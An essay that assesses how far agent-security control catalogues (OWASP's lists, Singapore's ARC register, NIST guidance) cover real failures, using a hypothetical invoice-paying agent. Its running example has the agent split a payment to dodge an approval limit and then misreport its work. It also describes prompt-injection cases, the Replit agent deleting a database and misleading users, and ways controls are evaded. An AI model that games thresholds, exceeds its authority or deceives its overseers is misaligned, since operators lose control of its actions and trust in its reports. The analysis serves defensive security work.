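# Control catalogues for tool-using AI agents and what they fail to cover

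## What a control catalogue is and what coverage means

A control catalogue is a published list of safeguards, written so that many organisations can choose from it instead of each writing their own. Such lists have existed for ordinary computer systems for decades. More recently, publishers have begun writing them for AI agents, programs in which an AI model sends email, edits records or pays bills as well as answering questions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, a non-profit foundation), Singapore's government and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all publish such lists. A company can work through one, have a control for every threat, and still lose money because of its own agent's actions.

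### How a tool-using agent works

A tool-using agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice asking industry how to secure such systems, describes them as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text, and the scaffolding software reads that text and carries out any actions.

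In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) described the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

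Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier in a database, and makes payments of up to $10,000 on its own. A manager has to approve larger payments. In a normal run, the model reads an invoice for $640 and outputs a database query. The software runs the query and returns the supplier's bank details. The model then outputs a payment request for $640, and the software sends the money and appends the receipt.

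A chatbot that misread the same invoice would write a wrong sentence, but the agent's mistake becomes a bank transfer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this delegated authority and lists two further differences from a chatbot: agents carry memory from one step to the next, and they take in material written by strangers, such as the invoice.

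### Controls, catalogues and threat taxonomies

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harmful event. The general US catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is 492 pages long. NIST compares it to a toolbox, from which an organisation picks the controls it needs for its own risks. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, which is optional for everyone else.

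A shared list of controls saves agencies from duplicating each other's work, gives them a common vocabulary, and lets one agency accept another's evidence about a control instead of assessing it again. A firm that has never run an AI agent can also learn from other people's bad experiences.

A threat taxonomy, by contrast, is an organised list of the ways a system can fail or come under attack. NIST publishes both a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and the catalogue just described. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, contains both kinds of list. The body of the paper sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (seven goals, including data theft and financial fraud), where the attack enters and what path it takes. An appendix sorts defences by where they act, such as on incoming documents or on the agent's planning. Someone still has to decide which defences address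 which attacks, because a taxonomy alone doesn't protect a system, and the controls in a catalogue may be sound but not address the threats a particular system faces.

### The four staple controls

Four controls turn up again and again in guidance on agents: permissions, sandboxes, approval gates and logs.

Permissions are a preventive control. If an agent has no access to an account or a tool, nothing the model outputs can change that. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that this access should end, or at least be reduced, when the task ends. The rule also applies within a tool. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in comments to NIST that an agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay arbitrary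 recipients. The invoice agent's payment tool could refuse any account number that is not already in the supplier database, provided the agent can read that database but not edit it. Narrower permissions also limit the tasks an agent can do. Anthropic accepts that an agent built to handle whatever a user asks needs broad access, and that other controls must then provide more of the protection.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits running code's access to files, network addresses, memory and processor time. The model can still output a destructive command, but the damage stays inside the sandbox. Dehghantanha recommends no network access by default and a fresh workspace for each session. A sandbox limits only what runs inside it. Bolin explained that in Codex, the sandbox applies to the built-in tool for running commands, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their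 own limits. A payment tool may well run outside the sandbox too, and even inside it, the tool would need to reach the bank.

An approval gate requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Dehghantanha would require approval for payments, external emails, destructive operations and privilege changes. A gate can prevent harm only if the person reviews the request. Anthropic warned of "consent fatigue", in which users who face a stream of requests start clicking yes out of habit, and noted that approving every action would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. So companies set thresholds, like the $10,000 here, and nobody reviews actions below them.

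Logs detect problems by recording what the agent did, usually for someone to read afterwards, although an automatic alert on the log can sometimes halt the next action. Dehghantanha calls for logs that nobody can alter undetected, stored on a separate machine that the agent and its tools cannot reach. The source of a record matters because a log of tool calls, which comes from the software that executed them, can differ from the agent's summary of its work, which comes from the model.

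### Four sources of failure

Which of these controls helps depends on what is behind the failure.

An outside attacker may plant text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. This is called prompt injection, and NIST calls the result "agent hijacking." For example, an invoice might carry small print, addressed to automated readers, stating that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent then pays $8,000 into that account. Security engineers have long known the general pattern as the confused deputy, in which a program that otherwise works correctly is tricked into misusing a power it holds. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) traces this to excess authority, meaning that the program should never have held that power.

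It may also be an honest error, as when a poor scan loses a decimal point and the agent reads $94.00 as $9,400. Testing the agent on a few sample invoices beforehand gives only limited reassurance because, as researchers at Princeton University told NIST, the same agent often produces different outcomes when given the same task under identical conditions.

A fault can also arise among several agents, none of which is obviously broken. Suppose the company has one agent read invoices and another pay them. Anthropic expects a supervising agent to trust a sub-agent's output more than raw outside data, so an instruction planted in an invoice may be trusted more as it passes from one agent to the next. Even without an attacker, the total will go unchecked if each agent's instructions leave that check to the other.

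The remaining case is the agent's own conduct. The company tells the invoice agent to clear every invoice by Friday. One is for $27,000, and the manager who must approve it is away. The agent sends three payments of $9,000, each under the approval limit, and reports that all invoices are paid and the work was routine. Splitting the payment is goal-directed misbehaviour, which means pursuing an objective by means the operator did not authorise. The report is deceptive behaviour because it misleads the agent's overseers about what it did. The supplier was owed the money, and the agent had permission to make each individual payment.

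Older lists have no obvious place for an uncompromised agent that does harm within its permissions. In West Virginia University's *Taxonomy of Threat Sources*, an ordinary list for IT risk assessment, the adversaries are individuals, groups, organisations and states, and the accidents are mistakes by users and administrators. Dehghantanha's five classes of adversary are also all people, even when they work through a compromised service. Anthropic made the same complaint about NIST's existing frameworks, which it said deal with outside adversaries and deliberate human misuse but not with this case. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. But NIST's request for information had already named uncompromised models that "pursue misaligned objectives" as a concern.

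*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks similarly, by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against bad people differ from defences against a bad AI. Its categories don't exactly match the ones here, since "misuse" there means that the user gives the harmful instruction, whereas the invoice agent's user is the victim. Shah and colleagues also warn that the categories overlap, and the line between honest error and goal-directed misbehaviour is especially blurry. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and a certain person's emails, meaning only the messages in both groups, and the agent deletes everything in either. That looks like a misreading, and the calendar trick looks like a workaround, yet both agents were pursuing the user's stated goal with access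 they legitimately had. Shah and colleagues draw the line at whether the system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, and acknowledge that they define knowing very broadly. A log of tool calls isn't enough to establish what an agent knew, and in the invoice case the main evidence is the agent's false report.

The staple controls act on the three invoice failures quite unevenly:

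| | Planted instruction ($8,000 to a new account) | Misread amount ($9,400 for a $94 invoice) | Split payment (three of $9,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Stop it, if the tool pays only accounts in the database | No effect: the supplier is genuine | No effect: the supplier and the total are genuine |
| Sandbox | No effect: the payment tool has to reach the bank | No effect, for the same reason | No effect, for the same reason |
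| Approval gate at $10,000 | Never triggers | Never triggers | Never triggers |
| Log | Shows an unfamiliar account | Shows the error to anyone who compares it with the invoice | Shows the pattern to anyone who adds up payments by supplier |

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, calls an agent that pursues misaligned objectives with legitimately granted access a "synthetic insider threat", and holds that conventional methods cannot detect it at all. That seems too strong for the invoice agent, since three equal payments to one supplier in an afternoon are visible in the log. But someone has to think to add them up, and a company worried about hackers and typing errors may not.

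### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage on paper is the share of listed threats that have at least one assigned control. Suppose the company lists the three invoice failures and writes "manager's approval above $10,000" beside each. Its coverage on paper is 100%, but no payment in the three cases reaches $10,000, so the approval rule stops none of them. Tested coverage is the share of listed threats that the controls stopped or detected in trials, and here it would be zero.

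Coverage can also change when only the list of threats changes, even though the company's safety stays the same. If a longer list has ten threats and the company has assigned controls to nine, coverage is 90%. If the company then splits the entry for planted instructions into six, one for each place the text might come from, and assigns the existing control to all six, coverage rises to 14 out of 15, or 93%. If it instead adds five entries for things the agent might do of its own accord, and no control addresses them, coverage falls to nine out of 15, or 60%.

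No way of drawing up the list is neutral. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of 66 studies, notes that one can organise threats by type of attack, by component, by the security objective at stake or by trust boundary (a point where data or commands pass between parts that trust each other to different degrees). The planted invoice could be one entry in a list organised by type of attack and several entries in a list organised another way.

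A coverage figure depends just as much on what counts as "assigned". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored published frameworks against 193 threats on a scale from 1 to 3, and counted a threat as covered if it scored at least 2, which stands for moderate, indirect guidance. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. If the threshold had been 3, which stands for a direct and specific mitigation, its coverage would have been 14.5%.

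This kind of count is easily mistaken for evidence of protection. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes a layered set of controls and, under the heading "Validation", matches the layers to the attacker tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a public taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The paper says the match helps confirm that the design effectively addresses those tactics, but the exercise did not involve running any attacks. It shows coverage only in the sense that every tactic has a corresponding layer. A list of attacker tactics would also omit the misread amount and the split payment.

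NIST's general catalogue separates the questions of which controls an organisation needs, whether it has implemented them, and what grounds it has for confidence that they are effective. Effective here means correctly implemented, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome. A coverage figure helps answer at most the first question. The company might buy a sandbox and find, as a Codex user could, that some of its tools run outside it. Or it might install the approval gate correctly and have it operate as intended at $10,000, yet still lose $27,000 in three smaller payments. Only trials that include that kind of behaviour would reveal the problem in advance, and the company would need enough of them to distinguish a control that works from one that passed by chance.

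## The OWASP threat list and Top 10 for agents

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that OWASP's Top 10 lists of software security risks have become a common baseline for companies' security work. The Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), a group within OWASP's GenAI Security Project, has written two lists about agents. The longer one numbers its threats from T1 upwards and suggests controls for each. The shorter one, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, runs from ASI01 to ASI10.

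### How OWASP built the lists

The threat list came first, in February 2025. Version 1.0 had 15 threats, T1 to T15, according to Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026), a vendor's handbook for security chiefs. The current version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), adds two, one on the protocols agents use to communicate and one on compromised components from outside suppliers. Most of the contributors work for security vendors and other technology companies, such as Palo Alto Networks, SAP and Intuit. The reviewers included staff from NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

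The group worked out what could go wrong from a diagram of a typical agent, including its model, tools, memory and data stores. It chose not to follow an established method such as STRIDE, which grew out of conventional software security, partly because such methods can discourage newcomers. It also left out general risks that other OWASP guides cover. Readers find the threats that apply to them by answering six questions: whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, involves people or works with other agents. The invoice agent plans its own steps, has a payment tool and reports to a manager, so at least three of the six groups of threats apply.

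The Top 10 followed in December 2025. In its press release, OWASP (2025) said the list drew on more than a year of work and more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. In *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), named JPMorgan, Airbus, and the UK's financial regulator and National Cyber Security Centre among those consulted. A review board that included members from NIST, the European Commission and Microsoft's AI red team also examined the list.

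Sotiropoulos described the evidence as real incidents and exploits combined with expert views. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names an incident for six of the ten entries. It describes the harm from the other four (privilege abuse, messages between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust) only in general terms, although it says of the whole list that "these are not theoretical risks." Neither the post nor the slides mention a vote or a scoring rule, so the choice and order of the entries seem to rest on the group's judgement. That judgement may well be good, but outsiders can't check it against a count of incidents.

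### The ten entries

The table condenses the definitions from Sotiropoulos and Microsoft. The controls come from Sotiropoulos's summary and the nearest entries in the threat list. The two lists match only approximately because OWASP numbers them separately.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Main controls | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent | Filter inputs, check plans, have a second model flag changes of goal | Yes |
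| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Narrow tool scopes, checks before each call, rate limits | Usually |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much access | Credentials tied to one workflow, privileges that expire | Not for the leak, but usually for the harm |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, plugin or model carries hidden instructions or flaws | Signed components, fixed versions, sandboxes for outside tools | Usually |
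| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Sandboxes, human review of code with high privileges | Usually |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory steers later tasks | Validation before storage, separate memory for each session, rollback | Yes |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Authentication, encryption, signed messages | Yes |
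| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | Checks against several sources, rate limits, separation of agents | No |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts confident output and approves something harmful | Confirmation of risky actions, filters for manipulated responses | Yes, in Sotiropoulos's definition |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts like a hostile insider | Limits on autonomy, behaviour monitoring, isolation | No |

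Goal hijack, the first entry, usually starts with prompt injection, which works because an agent receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. Sotiropoulos illustrated this with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it also collects earlier messages and attachments and sends them out, using the victim's permissions. The victim doesn't have to click on anything. In a slower version from the threat list, the attacker adds small sub-goals over time while the agent's reasoning continues to look logical.

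For this threat, OWASP recommends validating the agent's plans and having a second model flag significant departures from its goal. The second model might not flag the invoice agent, because the small print on the planted invoice changes the account number but the agent's goal is still to pay that supplier. A payment tool that refuses accounts outside the supplier database would protect better here than a goal check.

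Entries ASI02 to ASI07 differ mainly in how the attacker gets in. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, followed instructions on a web page to run a script, and the attacker's commands then got out of a misconfigured container and reached the host machine (ASI05). An attack on Google's Gemini put false facts into its long-term memory, and Gemini was still using them weeks later (ASI06).

But some of these failures can begin without an attacker. Microsoft's definition of tool misuse includes ambiguous instructions, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes privilege abuse as agents "unintentionally" reusing or leaking access. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant's powerful GitHub token ends up with a less privileged agent when one hands a task to the other. An attacker then uses the token to publish or delete a private repository.

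Cascading failures can happen without an attacker. For example, a detection agent might mistake ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents might trust the alert and shut systems down, causing an outage. A single agent's honest mistake is harder to classify. The $94 invoice that the agent reads as $9,400 becomes a cascading failure only if something else acts on the wrong figure. OWASP covers basic model errors under "misinformation" in its separate Top 10 for language models, so a company worried about the misread invoice would need that list as well.

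### Misplaced trust

ASI09 concerns people who believe an agent when they shouldn't. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, which distorts its verification of a supplier payment. The assistant then tells a finance worker that the payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified," and the worker approves the fraudulent payment. In a similar case under T15 (human manipulation) in the threat list, hidden instructions make an office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user sends the money.

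Both cases require an attacker. Without one, they would closely resemble the invoice agent's report that all its payments were routine, where the agent itself misleads the manager. Microsoft's wording could be stretched to include this, because it refers to abusing user trust without specifying who abuses it.

Even with a stretched definition, the controls don't fit. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a vendor's summary, lists human confirmation, tamper-proof logs, records of where content came from, warnings on high-impact actions, and detection of actions that diverge from the agent's plan. The log would help if someone read it, but the invoice agent never had to ask for confirmation because it kept each payment under $10,000. It also followed its stated plan, which was to pay every invoice by Friday, so there was no divergence to detect.

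To reduce reviewers' fatigue, OWASP's threat list suggests giving them clear, concise AI-written explanations so that they can decide faster. This could make matters worse if the agent under review writes the explanation, because the manager then gets a shorter version of the same false account. To avoid this, a separate system would have to write the explanation from the payment records.

### Rogue agents and deceptive behaviour

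The split payment fits best under ASI10. Sotiropoulos describes a rogue agent as one that has become "misaligned or compromised" and acts independently, like an insider threat. The cause may be repeated injections or a compromised component, but it may also be behavioural drift, which requires no attacker. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry covers how an agent acts once it has begun to diverge, whatever the cause. It lists several patterns, including scheming, in which an agent appears compliant while pursuing a hidden objective.

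The main example is an incident at Replit, a company whose coding agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting it. OWASP's Top 10 lists the incident under rogue agents, while its threat list puts it under supply chain attacks, although the account there involves no attacker and no compromised supplier. That account attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran outside a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. These lessons are useful, but a company could act on all of them without considering why the agent misreported what it had done.

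T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviours, addresses that question more directly. In the threat list's main table, it covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", and it differs from hallucination because the behaviour comes from the agent's reasoning. None of its five scenarios requires an attacker. In one, a trading agent makes unauthorised trades to reach a profit target. In another, an agent falsely claims to have a vision impairment so that a person it hires will solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

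Attackers reappear in the longer description of T7 elsewhere in the document, which begins with them exploiting prompt injection. Two of the three worked examples also involve an attacker. The example closest to the invoice agent is a system that handles employees' expense claims. It puts processing speed ahead of security checks to meet its service targets, and an attacker exploits this to get fraudulent claims through. The invoice agent was under the same kind of pressure, from a Friday deadline, but it cut a corner without anyone exploiting it.

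The description matters because the recommended controls follow from it. The threat list groups its detailed advice into six playbooks and refers readers with a T7 problem to the first. That playbook's first stated aim is to prevent attackers from manipulating the agent's intent, and it recommends blocking unintended goal shifts and tracking how often an agent tries to change its goals. The invoice agent had the same goal on Friday as on Monday, so there was no goal change for these controls to block or track.

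The measures more likely to catch it are in the third playbook, which doesn't list T7 among its threats. One requires explicit approval for financial tool use, presumably including payments under $10,000. Another detects chains of commands that get around a security policy, and splitting a payment fits that description fairly well.

The main table lists some controls aimed at deception itself, including checking whether an agent behaves consistently, using models that verify truthfulness, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail). But it gives no procedure or pass mark for any of them, and it describes the threat as "at an early stage."

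### Output validation as a control for deception

OWASP recommends MAESTRO to readers who want a fuller method for finding threats. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents and services around it. A companion *Mitigation Catalog*, which credits OWASP's guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems, lists controls for each layer and links them to T-numbered threats. It links thirteen controls to T7, one of them only in combination with memory poisoning.

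The first of the thirteen is output validation. The software checks the model's output against expected formats, value ranges and business rules before acting on it, and rejects whatever fails. Suppose the company builds this for its invoice agent. Each payment request must name a supplier in the database and an existing invoice. Payments above $10,000 must also have a matching approval in a system that only managers can edit. At the end of the day, the agent must report which invoices it paid, and the software compares that list with the bank's records.

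| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims that the manager approved a $27,000 payment | Caught: there is no matching approval |
| Reports an unpaid invoice as paid | Caught: the bank has no such payment |
| Invents an invoice to justify a payment | Caught, provided the agent cannot add invoices to the system itself |
| Splits $27,000 into three payments of $9,000 | Passes, unless a rule compares each payment with the full invoice or adds them up |
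| Calls the split payment routine | Passes: the report is in the right format and the listed payments are real |
| Writes that the supplier asked for instalments, when it did not | Passes: nothing in the records contradicts it |

So output validation is useful for catching false statements about facts that the company records somewhere the agent can't edit. It does little to catch omissions or false reasons. The company could add a rule against part payments to catch this trick, but someone would have to think of the trick first, and the rule would also block instalments to suppliers who really do accept them. An agent that can edit invoice records could get around the rule by entering one invoice as three.

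Some of the other T7 controls would help much more than others. Separation of duties, under which no single role can both approve and execute a payment, would stop the split if the company applied it strictly. But the agent could then no longer pay smaller bills alone, because someone else would have to approve each one. Behavioural profiling looks for departures from an agent's usual pattern, so whether it would catch the split depends on whether three payments to one supplier in an afternoon are unusual for that agent.

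System prompt hardening means writing clearer limits into the agent's standing instructions. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an internal trial of such safety instructions with 60 prompts mapped to the Top 10, 45 of them adversarial. With no other safeguard, the policy violation rate was 26.67%, and Microsoft concluded that instruction-following should not count as a security boundary. The trial measured resistance to hostile prompts, so the rate for an agent under deadline pressure could be higher or lower.

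Some of the thirteen controls act only on people, such as telling stakeholders about the fines for breaking compliance rules and providing a channel for whistleblowers. A hard limit on an agent's financial transactions per session would bear directly on the split payment, but it is listed under three other threats and not T7. A limit of $20,000 would have stopped the third $9,000 payment, though on a busy day it would also stop some legitimate payments.

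Under the catalogue's instructions, every threat of high or critical severity should have at least one preventive and one detective control. For T7, output validation and monitoring for anomalous output would meet this requirement, even though the split payment could pass both. A later step checks whether the controls exist in the software. The catalogue includes red-team exercises, but as a deterrent, with a recommendation to publish summary findings "to demonstrate active defense."

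The catalogue and OWASP's current threat list also number threats differently. T17 is supply chain compromise in the threat list but semantic drift in the catalogue, where it means that an agent's searchable index no longer matches the source documents. A company that matched the two by number would therefore apply a control for semantic drift, such as re-indexing files, to a supply chain threat such as malicious plugins.

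### From a ranking to working controls

The case for a short list is mostly practical. Keren Katz, the Top 10's other co-lead, said in OWASP's press release that the available information about attacks on agents is "overwhelming." Helen Oakley, a member of the initiative's core team, said that security teams are asking where to start. Ten entries fit on a page, and a buyer, a developer and an auditor can all use the same names for them. On its page for the Top 10 (2025), OWASP calls the list a starting point.

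Broad agreement also helps a list spread. Microsoft has already matched features of its Copilot Studio and Agent 365 products to the entries. Many of the other endorsements come from companies that sell agent security products. These endorsements are reasonable evidence that the industry will use the list, but not that following it prevents harm.

OWASP suggests mitigations for the risks it ranks, but many leave the difficult decisions to the reader. For tool misuse, the threat list recommends setting "clear operational boundaries." The invoice company had one, at $10,000. For ASI09, Microsoft cites features that prevent leaks of sensitive data and detect risky interactions. Preventing leaks addresses the part of ASI09's definition about extracting information, but does much less for a manager who believes a false report. Both companies could still list a mitigation beside the entry. This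 vagueness probably helps explain why the coverage score described earlier for OWASP's work on agents falls so sharply when only direct and specific mitigations count.

One principle in the list, "least agency", comes closer to addressing the problem. Aikido, a security vendor, summarises it as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what the invoice agent can reach. Least agency would also limit what it decides alone, such as whether to pay an invoice in parts, but someone still has to turn the principle into a rule.

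OWASP has since published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide for people who build and defend agents. Released on 10 November, it gives more detail than a ten-item list can on system design, identity and access, runtime protection, supply chains and assurance testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. OWASP's description of the guide doesn't mention deception or agents that exceed their authority.

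The other addition, the Agent Control Standard, deals with where a control sits in the software. OWASP (2026) announced it in September, alongside a new Top 10 for language models. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms should expose "middleware hooks", points where separate software can step in while the agent is running. It also defines how to enforce safety policies through those hooks, so that a company can write a policy once and use it with agents built on different frameworks. According to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, written by one of the standard's founding contributors, a supervising program can permit, deny, modify or defer an action before it happens.

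For the invoice agent, this would improve on a fixed approval limit. A policy attached to the payment tool could add up everything sent to a supplier that week and hold the second $9,000 payment until the manager returned. It would work whatever the agent wrote in its report, because it would rely on the payment requests. But the standard supplies only the hook and a way to express the policy. The company still has to decide that payments to one supplier need adding up.

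## Singapore's catalogue, organised by what an agent can do

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, based its catalogue, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, on what an agent can do rather than on a list of attacks. If the invoice company started from its agent's ability to send money, it might think sooner of adding up payments. GovTech designed the framework for central teams that oversee many agents across an organisation.

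### How the framework works

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) traces every risk to an agent's components, its design or its capabilities. The components of a single agent are its model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how the whole system fits together, including how agents share work, what each agent can access and what the system records. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own. The framework lists 13, including planning, choosing tools, browsing the web, making business transactions and running code.

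Every agent has components and a design, so the risks from those apply to all agents, while the risks from a capability apply only to agents that have it. An agent that only answers questions therefore gets a shorter list of risks than one that pays bills.

A risk enters the register if it comes from one of these sources, leads to a recognised kind of harm, and involves one of three failure modes: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. Agent failure includes misalignment as well as poor performance, so the register can in principle include both the misread amount and the split payment. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This excludes speculative risks, but it also excludes new kinds of misconduct until someone has documented them.

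GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* lists technical controls for each risk and assigns each control one of three levels. Level 0 controls are fundamental, and no team can waive them. Teams should adopt Level 1 controls or "adapt meaningfully and sensibly". Level 2 controls are good to consider, especially for high-risk systems.

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 distinct controls. *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a listing by an outside company, LatticeFlow AI, gives 46 risks and 108 controls for the December 2025 version. The second control total is higher because LatticeFlow counts a control once for each risk it appears under. Human approval of high-impact actions, for example, appears under five risks.

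All 46 risks have at least one control, so the register's coverage on paper is 100%. But some controls seem to be matched to the wrong risks. In the version that Khoo and colleagues printed, the controls for prompt injection through malicious files are to prioritise search results from trusted websites and to log the system's health. Neither would stop malicious instructions in the small print of an invoice. Circuit breakers, which stop one agent's failure from spreading to others, appear under attacks that intercept messages. Part of the table seems to have slipped by a row during editing, which doesn't change the coverage figure.

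### The method applied to the invoice agent

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the method on two hypothetical systems. One is a research assistant that searches the web and writes reports. It starts with 38 applicable risks, of which ten turn out to be relevant, and those ten call for 17 controls. The other builds simple web apps for people who can't code, and has 48 applicable risks, 25 of them relevant. (The examples must use an older register, since the printed one has only 46 risks.)

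The company would first list the invoice agent's capabilities. The agent plans its work, chooses between tools, writes reports, makes payments, reads files and a database, and connects to the bank's software. The printed register lists 16 risks for those capabilities, in addition to the 18 that come with any agent's components and design.

The company then scores each of the 34 risks from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each score. A risk counts as relevant only if it meets both minimums. The research assistant's minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while the app builder's are 3 and 3 because its hypothetical owner is more cautious. If the invoice company also picks 3 and 3, four of its risks might come out as follows, using made-up scores. The controls for planted text come from an earlier edition of the register because the printed ones don't fit.

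| Risk | Impact, likelihood | Main controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a file | 4, 5 | Scan outside files, filter for injected instructions | Wording the filter doesn't recognise |
| A model that isn't capable or reliable enough | 3, 4 | Compare models before deployment, approve high-impact actions, keep logs | Misread amounts below the approval limit |
| Unauthorised transactions | 4, 3 | Confirm payments, have a separate program execute them, check for fraud | Several payments that each look authorised |
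| Insufficient alignment of the model | 4, 2 | None, because likelihood is below the threshold | The whole risk |

The register includes some good controls against unauthorised transactions. One requires a user to confirm any business transaction before the agent commits to it. Applied literally, it would require confirmation of each $9,000 payment, but also of the $640 invoice. Because it is a Level 1 control, the company may adapt it. The obvious adaptation is to require confirmation only above $10,000, which would bring back the rule the agent got around.

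Another Level 1 control lets the agent only propose transactions, which a separate controller then executes. This is more promising because the controller could compare the total paid with the invoice. A third control applies fraud detection to the agent's proposed transactions, and a fraud check could look for several payments just under a limit. But fraud detection is only Level 2. The printed table also places it under leaked credentials, so a company that looked up unauthorised transactions could miss it.

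The fourth row of the table is more worrying. Khoo and colleagues rate misalignment in their research assistant at 2 for impact, because a person checks its output, and 1 for likelihood, because its task is narrow. The invoice company could make the same argument about likelihood, since paying invoices is also a narrow task, but the agent split the payment while doing that task.

A risk has to pass both thresholds, so one with the highest possible impact still drops out if it seems unlikely. The paper's likelihood scores draw partly on demonstrated cases. That works reasonably well for prompt injection, which researchers can reproduce and attackers have used repeatedly. But when agents successfully hide their misconduct, there are few cases to count, so the likelihood score for that risk will tend to be too low.

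The last step is to record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. Khoo and colleagues expect this to be significant for agents. GovTech Singapore lists common sources, including filters that miss new attacks, configuration mistakes, and interactions between two capabilities. The invoice company's entry might read, "The agent could split a large payment into smaller ones, and its report might not show this." If the company can't accept that risk, it has to add a measure, such as a rule in the payment controller, or limit the agent to preparing payments for someone else to send.

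### The entry on deceptive behaviour

An earlier 2025 edition of the register had an entry for "Engaging in deceptive behaviour through pursuing or prioritising other goals". GovTech Singapore placed it under reasoning and problem-solving, which was then a separate capability. Its one control was to give the agent a scratchpad where it could record its "inner thoughts".

The scratchpad would help if the invoice agent wrote, "The manager is away, so I'll keep each payment under the limit," and a person or monitoring program read the note before the money left, recognised the problem and had the power to stop the payment. The control mentions only the scratchpad, not a reader or the power to intervene. It also relies on the agent to write down its real reasons, although the risk is that the agent misleads people. If the agent instead wrote that the supplier prefers instalments, the note could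 make a reader more confident in the payment. Experiments on logged reasoning provide some evidence of how often models disclose their real reasons.

The December 2025 version no longer has a separate reasoning capability, and the deception entry is gone too. The closest replacement is RISK-002, insufficient alignment of the model's behaviour. It concerns models whose learned objectives don't reliably match the user's goals, their instructions or the organisation's policies. That covers pursuing other goals, but the description doesn't mention misleading anyone. LatticeFlow AI reproduces its five controls in full, and each depends on some assumptions:

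| Control | Level | What has to be true for it to catch deception |
|---|---|---|
| Review the model's system card, the developer's account of its limits and safety tests | 2 | The developer tested for similar deception, found it and published the result |
| Compare several models on following instructions, performance and safety | 0 | The tests include similar pressures, and the model behaves the same way in tests as at work |
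| Require human approval for high-impact actions | 1 | The action counts as high-impact, and the approver has facts that don't come from the agent |
| Log all model inputs and outputs for regular review | 0 | The misconduct shows in the log, and someone notices it in time |
| Send an alert when behaviour drifts past set thresholds | 1 | Deception changes something the company measures, and the baseline period was free of it |

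These controls are more useful than the scratchpad alone. Comparing models could reveal a problem before any money is at stake, if the company thought to include a large invoice, a Friday deadline and an absent manager in the comparison. The log would contain the three payment requests and any reasoning the model wrote in its output. Drift alerts, like behavioural profiling, compare the agent's behaviour with what is usual for it, so they would not flag the split if the agent had been dividing payments since its first day.

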